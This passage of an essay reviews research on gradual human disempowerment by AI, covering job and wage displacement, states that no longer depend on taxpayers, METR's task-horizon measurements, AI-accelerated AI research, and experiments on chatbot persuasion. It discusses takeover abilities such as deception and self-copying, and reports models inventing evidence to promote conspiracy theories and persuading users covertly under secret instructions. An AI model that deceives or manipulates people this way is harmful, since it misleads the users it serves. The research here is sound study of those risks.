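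The example works because the firm has only one AI system. If the firm can rent another copy for $5 an hour, half an hour of AI time costs $2.50, and that becomes the most the person can earn. Comparative advantage means there will nearly always be some wage at which a person is worth hiring, but that wage may be too low to live on. It protects wages only as long as the chips and electricity that AI needs are scarce. The researcher Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that people, unlike software, need food, and that landowners could receive a growing share of income as machine labour multiplies. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125, though he has some hope that people will continue to complement machines.

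### What the job figures show so far

In April 2025, Drago and Laine predicted the order in which companies would replace people with AI. When the first useful AI agents arrived, most firms would hire fewer juniors rather than fire anyone, since juniors do the simplest tasks and regularly leave or get promoted anyway. Layoffs would come later, perhaps when a recession gave managers an excuse, and would move up the company one level at a time.

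Recent American job figures look like the beginning of this displacement. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit group. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring people, rather than from workers losing jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

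The study names AI only as a possible cause, and cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. The 1.5 million figure is measured against a trend line, so a different choice of years would change it. The figures on job postings are better evidence because they separate industries by how much they use AI, but the industries that adopted AI fastest may also have hired too many people in 2021. The Burning Glass Institute subtitled the study "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which is more confident than the study's caveats.

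RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*) reports that the group started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. The group exists because its founders already expected AI to displace workers, though that is no reason to reject the numbers.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was down 6.7% in the occupations with the heaviest AI use compared with the others, but employment showed no detectable change. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of 5.8 million workers.

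This would be expected from the wage example if workers accepted less money to keep their jobs. However, the losses were largest among service workers (24.3%) and the lowest-paid quarter of workers (10.7%), while top earners showed no significant effect. If AI were mainly undercutting office professionals, the pattern would probably be reversed. Something else may have held back low-paid work after 2023.

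Forecasters at the consultancy McKinsey are more optimistic. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, many in healthcare, construction and management. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

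All of this is weak evidence for the replacement argument as a whole. It suggests that some employers may need fewer junior office workers, but an economy that has added 4.4 million other jobs still needs people. It is also a poor measure of workers' power, because workers could keep their jobs and still lose bargaining power if their employers knew they could replace them at short notice.

Adoption may also be slow. Drago and Laine say that obstacles such as regulation, unions, sceptical managers and high costs could delay it, and they expect industries that run on prestige or personal relationships to hold out longest. One critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that slow change is reassuring, because once the problem has begun people will understand it much better and will have powerful AI to help them solve it, a chance they would not have after a takeover.

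Kulveit replies to a similar argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He argues that weaker AI will already have spread through the companies and governments building very capable AI by the time it arrives, and that people will matter less to them. A hiring freeze is also easier to miss than a factory closure that puts a thousand angry people out of work on the same day. Graduates who never get a first job don't know each other and can't be sure why nobody hired them. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but they still have to notice that something is wrong.

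### States that don't need their taxpayers

Governments depend on people too. Citizens pay taxes, serve in the army and apply the law as officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states more responsive to their people. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse an order to put down a protest, so even a dictator has to keep the support of some of the population.

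AI could weaken each of these ties. If most of the economy's output comes from AI, so will most of the tax revenue, and the state will gain less from educating people. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd, and the state could use surveillance to stop protests before they grow. The result might look like good government for a long time, with less crime, less corruption and better services. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

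Rentier states give an idea of how governments behave when they don't depend on taxpayers. These countries live on rents from a resource, usually oil, rather than on taxing what their people produce. They often suffer from a resource curse, in which great natural wealth goes with slow growth and widespread poverty. Drago and Laine argue that AI will cause a similar "intelligence curse", in which companies and governments that earn their money from AI will have little financial reason to invest in people.

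Jobs may not be safe even where customers will always want a human. Drago and Laine say that parents may well prefer human teachers, but that a government with no need for educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies about as much as oil states depend on oil, which provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

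Some oil states have improved their people's lives far more than others. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single ruler for decades afterwards, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

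A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers may still look after them. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and that their public spending reflects the threats they see. If that is right, AI weakens an incentive that oil left in place, because a ruler with an army of loyal machines has less reason to fear a revolt, and so less reason to buy people off.

Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and ordinary Norwegians have benefited. The country was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for the countries where most of the leading AI companies are based. But about 70%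 of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries and police. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but no country has yet tested whether a democracy would survive if the state needed nothing from its citizens.

### Owners and voters

People might lose their wages to AI and still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human labour may become worthless but argues that there is no reason to expect AI systems to own anything. If they don't, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

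The critic still expects a grim outcome in which a few people hold nearly all the power, because only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on. The critic guesses that a world where everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If AI does what its owners want, a few dozen people would control the leading states and companies, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. It's hard to see why they would keep competing until none of them had any control left.

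Kulveit replied in the discussion below the critique that owning shares today may not protect anyone, because it is hard to pick the winners in such a fast-changing economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good financial advice.

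Kulveit added that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. The critic replied that this is already true. It is, but today's governments need productive people and businesses, so they have a strong reason to protect private property. If the replacement argument is right, that reason weakens just as people come to depend on their property for everything.

Kulveit doubts that the few dozen people at the top control their institutions as firmly as the critic assumes. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects customs in the king's name, although the king now has almost no say in it. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their powers slowly and subtly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which is closer to a takeover. The example is a poor illustration of gradual change, but it does show that a person can keep a title long after losing its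 power.

On this point, Drago and Laine are closer to the critic than to Kulveit. They fear a permanent aristocracy of people who owned capital when AI replaced labour, though their worst case is human extinction. Such an aristocracy might also be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove it and it wasted most of humanity's potential.

Most people own little capital, but in a democracy they could vote to share the proceeds of AI. In his post on shell games, Kulveit complains that defenders of each institution rely on another one to save it. Economists expect the state to redistribute income, and people who worry about the state expect democratic culture to restrain it. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but he thinks all of these institutions would weaken for the same reason, so none can be counted on to rescue the others. Redistribution also makes citizens depend on the government,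 so they have to keep it happy, whereas a government that lives on their taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. Irwin and Brown describe an essay by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who thinks governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments because a tight labour market gives workers options.

A reader of Kulveit's post objected that modern economies already support many people who don't work, and institutions haven't abandoned them. This may be the best objection from everyday life. Pensioners, for example, do rather well in many democracies, which shows that votes and affection can protect people the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. Another reader made a similar reply, and added that societies have sometimes treated people they considered useless with terrible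 cruelty. If nobody's work mattered, pensioners would lose their working allies, or at least those allies would lose their leverage.

People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario for treating technology as the driver of history. He argues that in both accounts feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do to them, perhaps before it happens, and so to redirect, slow or reverse the process. He thinks the worst disruption may come both from advanced AI and from how societies react when they expect it.

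This seems to be a weakness in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion against resistance. But neither they nor Jedlička shows whether this influence would usually overcome resistance. Jedlička's historical parallels are, as he says, mainly illustrations. Earlier workers who resisted machines could also threaten to stop working, and this threat is weakest when the machines can do the whole job, so resistance is likely to work better early on.

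### Broad, cheap competence

Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence through many small changes in how institutions work, without any single great advance in AI. AI capability still matters, though. In the example of the $100 report, the worker's hour fell from $95 to $5 only because the AI learned to check as well as to research. A model of this pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also starts with capability, which leads to wide use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford to live.

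Replacing human workers requires different capabilities from taking over. An AI system that could outwit every government would be dangerous even if it were expensive and only one copy existed. To replace workers, a system has to be only about as good as an ordinary employee, but it must be reliable, cheap, and able to do nearly every part of the job. For example, a system that is brilliant at mathematics will not replace an accounts department if it costs $1,000 an hour and can't be trusted to send an invoice.

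The economic and political parts of the argument also depend on AI having different abilities. Software that does office work could hold down the wages of millions of people, and this may have started. But a state could do without its people only if it also had machines to repair roads, guard prisons and fight wars. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers fairly soon, but they think robots that could do this other work are further away.

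## How capable AI must be to displace humans, and how capable it is

Takeover and replacement call for roughly the same abilities in different amounts, as the table shows.

| Ability | What takeover needs | What replacement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Long independent work | Plans that run for weeks without anyone correcting them | Whole assignments finished, almost every time |
| Strategic planning | Enough to outwit organised opponents | Little, except in senior jobs |
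| AI research | Optional, but could supply the other abilities quickly | Optional, with the same effect |
| Physical work | Little at first, if people will do it | A lot, in manual jobs and public services |
| Low cost | Hardly matters | Essential |

For takeover, Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add deception, a system's awareness of its own situation, and the ability to copy itself. They think these abilities may be by-products of ordinary progress, since a system that writes better code might also write the code that copies it. Tests of programming ability are therefore relevant to the risk of takeover.

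### Long independent work

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Human working time here measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time.

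METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, the curve has a simple form, where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task:

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

A model with a 40-hour horizon would then complete half of all 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The real curves are steeper or shallower than this, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks. Still, a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week, because an employer may need 99% reliability. A system too unreliable to do payroll might still be dangerous, since a hacker who can retry as often as he likes needs a much lower success rate.

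METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of early versions of GPT-4 at under four minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since 5 hours 20 minutes doubled three times is about 43 hours.

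The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92.

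Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles steadily, its ability may not be improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends on the measure used.

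### Judgement and strategy

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. METR also likens its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, so a task that takes the testers two hours might take an experienced employee much less time.

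Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons he derives from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a 10-hour horizon on tests corresponds to about 18 minutes on the company's own work. Naam estimated the test horizons from a different index of capability, and staff may give models harder work as the models improve, but a factor of 33 is too large for these problems to explain. The research group Epoch AI had a similar result with its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

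Strategic planning is harder still to test, because a plan may take months to succeed or fail. This delay also makes it harder to train. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but no computer can quickly check whether a research programme or a political campaign was a good idea. The nearest evidence comes from the judgement tasks in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

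The ability to judge what opponents will do next matters more for takeover than the ability to complete week-long programming tasks. A system that can break into a computer but lacks this judgment is a serious criminal tool, but it probably couldn't take power. Designing a test for METR is only loosely related to outwitting a government, though, so poor results on the first are weak evidence about the second.

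### AI research

If AI could do AI research, every other ability in the table would arrive sooner, as Good argued in 1965. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

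Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that scores on Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

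Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. This is good practice, but it doesn't let readers check the redacted evidence.

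The speed-up need not conflict with the models' poor results on judgement. Suppose a research team spends 60% of its time writing code and running experiments, and 40% choosing what to try. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and doesn't change the second, the team needs 46% of the original time, so it works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, the team would work only 2.5 times as fast. With these made-up numbers, a company could double its pace using models that are bad at choosing what to try, but it would need models that are good at it to go much faster.

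METR's findings partly support this picture. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". But Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, with each faster year producing AI that speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. The models' weak results at designing tests, which is part of AI research, are a reason to doubt that the acceleration will compound.

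Fast research also doesn't mean today's models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Physical work and cost

To do physical work, AI needs both robots and models that can control them. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that even leading models struggled with some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space. This suggests that machines were not yet capable enough to replace humans in manual jobs and public services.

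The time horizon leaves out cost, and running the AI may cost less than checking its work. Suppose a model attempts a five-hour task for $20, and a person who earns $100 an hour spends an hour checking the result. If the model succeeds half the time, each finished task costs $240, compared with $500 for a person to do the whole task. If the model succeeds one time in five and checking takes two hours, each finished task costs $1,100. Work that is easy to check will therefore become cheap to automate long before work that is hard to check.

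### Forecasts

Past forecasts help show how far to trust new ones. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. But a horizon of one working week (about 40 hours) in November is already at the top of the range she had thought likely for the end of the year.

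Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. But Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically.

Forecasters disagree much more about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's assessment points to full recursive self-improvement, perhaps within a year, with AI taking over the work of improving AI, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Naam thinks such forecasts are far too fast. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario, has AI completing tasks in 2027 that would take people years. At 80% reliability, its horizons are more than 110 times as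 long as those OpenAI and Google found on their own work. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts.

Mowshowitz relies on AI's progress on tests and Naam on its performance at work, so each could be right about what he measures. Naam's figures are the better guide to replacement, because employers need AI that can do their messy work. They are less reassuring about takeover. Carlsmith thinks hacking is one of the abilities that bring power, and hacking is much closer to METR's tests, some of which are cybersecurity tasks, than to ordinary office work.

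### From capability to risk

Differences like these have a large effect on estimates of the danger. For any given date,

*risk* = *P*(capability by then) × *P*(catastrophe, given the capability)

Two people might agree that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe once AI is capable enough. If one puts the chance of AI reaching that capability by 2035 at 5% and the other at 80%, they arrive at risks of 1% and 16%. They could then argue about whether AI is dangerous without noticing that they disagree only about how soon it will be capable enough.

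The formula is useful for finding such cases, but it assumes that no catastrophe can happen without the capability. If both people also see a 3% chance of disaster from weaker systems in a world where the stronger ones never arrive, their totals become 3.9% and 16.6%, and their disagreement shrinks from sixteenfold to about fourfold. Anyone who takes gradual replacement or the influence concern seriously has reason to include a term for this risk.

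It also treats the two probabilities as separate, but someone who expects the capability soon may also expect less time to prepare for it. If the first person lowers the 20% to 10% for this reason and the second raises it to 30%, they end up at 0.5% and 24%. The date can also make a disagreement look deeper than it is, because a person who says 5% by 2035 might say 80% by 2060, and so expect the same danger later.

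The formula also doesn't show which of the two probabilities people disagree about. If two people both put the capability at 80%, but one puts what follows at 1% and the other at 20%, their overall estimates are as far apart as the first pair's.

### Do capability forecasts explain the disagreement?

In their study of podcast guests, Koçak and colleagues traced most disputes over existential risk to differences in forecasts and beliefs about causes. Opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance, while LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as he says they always have.

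The speed of progress belongs to the first half of the formula and the chance of recovery to the second, so capability forecasts are a main cause of the disagreement but not the only one. Some forecasts of greater capability are also a reason for optimism. LeCun hopes that personal AI assistants will block manipulation, which requires them to be at least as smart as the AI that attempts it. If he is right, more capable AI also means better defences, so faster progress need not mean more danger.

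Capability matters less in the dispute about jobs. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree on three questions that better measurement of AI's capabilities would not settle: whether the gains will go to a few people, whether the labour market will correct itself without government help, and how much disruption is acceptable.

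The study sorts disagreements by kind but doesn't estimate how much of the gap in perceived risk each kind explains. It also compares separate interviews, and the interviewees might have conceded some points if they had talked to each other. In an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues cite, though, opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and still converged very little. The forecasts will prove right or wrong in time, but the argument about recovery is harder to settle safely, because the decisive evidence would be an irreversible failure.

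## How AI changes what people believe

The dispute over displacement is largely about systems that don't exist yet. Influence is easier to study, because researchers can ask people what they think, have them talk to a chatbot that tries to change their minds, and then ask again. Persuasion is only one part of the concern about influence, but it is the part that the best experiments study. Some also test whether the average effect on each person rises with the model's capability.

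### Bigger models and better training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the models shifted agreement by about 9 points on average towards the position they argued for. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

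To isolate the effect of size, the team gave the same basic training in conversation to open models (ones anyone can download) ranging from very small to very large. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, added 1.8 points of persuasion. With commercial models included, the figure was 1.6. The commercial models alone showed no reliable trend, probably because each company does its own post-training.

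Post-training could affect a model's persuasiveness more than training compute does. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart. They were apparently the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the study's estimate, even 100 times as much training compute would add only 3.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than Grok-3, which probably took about 12 times as much compute to train.

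The result shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its persuasiveness, but not that a less capable model persuades just as well. The comparison is between compute and post-training, and a model's capability depends on both. Post-training can train a model to reason and write better as well as to flatter, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed.

The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Their best method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known changes in opinion, so that it could predict the change from the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the reward model predicted how persuasive each would be, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This selection did not make the persuading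 model itself more capable.

This method took a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The gain averaged 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar to leave much choice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could use this method to persuade others without facing the safeguards on commercial models. That seems right, but the small Llama's result depended heavily on a version of GPT-4o, which chose its replies.

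Personalisation had a much smaller effect, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than one. To test it, the team gave some models a person's reasons for their opinion, and in some conditions their age, gender and party as well. In these experiments, a generic argument worked almost as well as the kind of tailored political message people have worried about since the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

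### Facts, true and false

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

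The advice doesn't help every model, though. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the same instruction to use facts. It helped three of them slightly but cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from about 17 points to 13.

Many of the factual claims were also wrong. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% with the facts instruction and 78% without it. Across all instructions, its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points below the older version's. The reward model also lowered accuracy, by about 2 points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests this may be because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. Lying doesn't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the team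 told the largest Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

False claims may be just as persuasive as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. The first of four experiments used GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it debunked it, and the difference in size was not significant. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards promoted conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence.

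A second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, lowered that person's belief to 10%. Corrections usually left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But these corrections came straight after the lies, and propagandists don't provide them.

Debunking did have some advantages over promotion. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Debunking also had a much larger effect on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by less than 9, whichever model was used. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

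Developers can also give debunking an advantage over promotion. Instructing models to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion to 4.6 points, while the effect of debunking stayed at 11. Some models instructed to promote a theory with true facts argued against it instead. The rest misled people by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context, which is hard for a fact-checker to catch.

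GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies even when the instructions allowed it to invent evidence, and belief in them fell by 14 points among the people who talked to it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points under the same instructions, and Grok 4 by 21. All three were among the most capable models of their time, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to behave.

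### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the best of 1,154 contestants in an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost to the AI, 43 of them returned for another eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

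| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament contestants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI won because it could say more in the time available. A debater's average reply was 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the team limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

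It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. People did not check the claims very well, since how much a partner had misled them was almost unrelated to whether they felt the partner had lied.

Some of the rules favoured the AI. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so a campaigner who could paste prepared paragraphs might do better. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, whereas a lot of persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients.

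In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the team overstates this result, because giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing petitions. But a model's effect on what people think can be a poor guide to its effect on what they do, and presenting many facts works less well for getting people to act than for changing their minds.

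Most of the change in opinion also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

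All these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but outside studies people mostly ask chatbots about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test something closer to ordinary use. They recruited registered voters in three American states, let them get used to the chatbot for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

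One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers then treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted this vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

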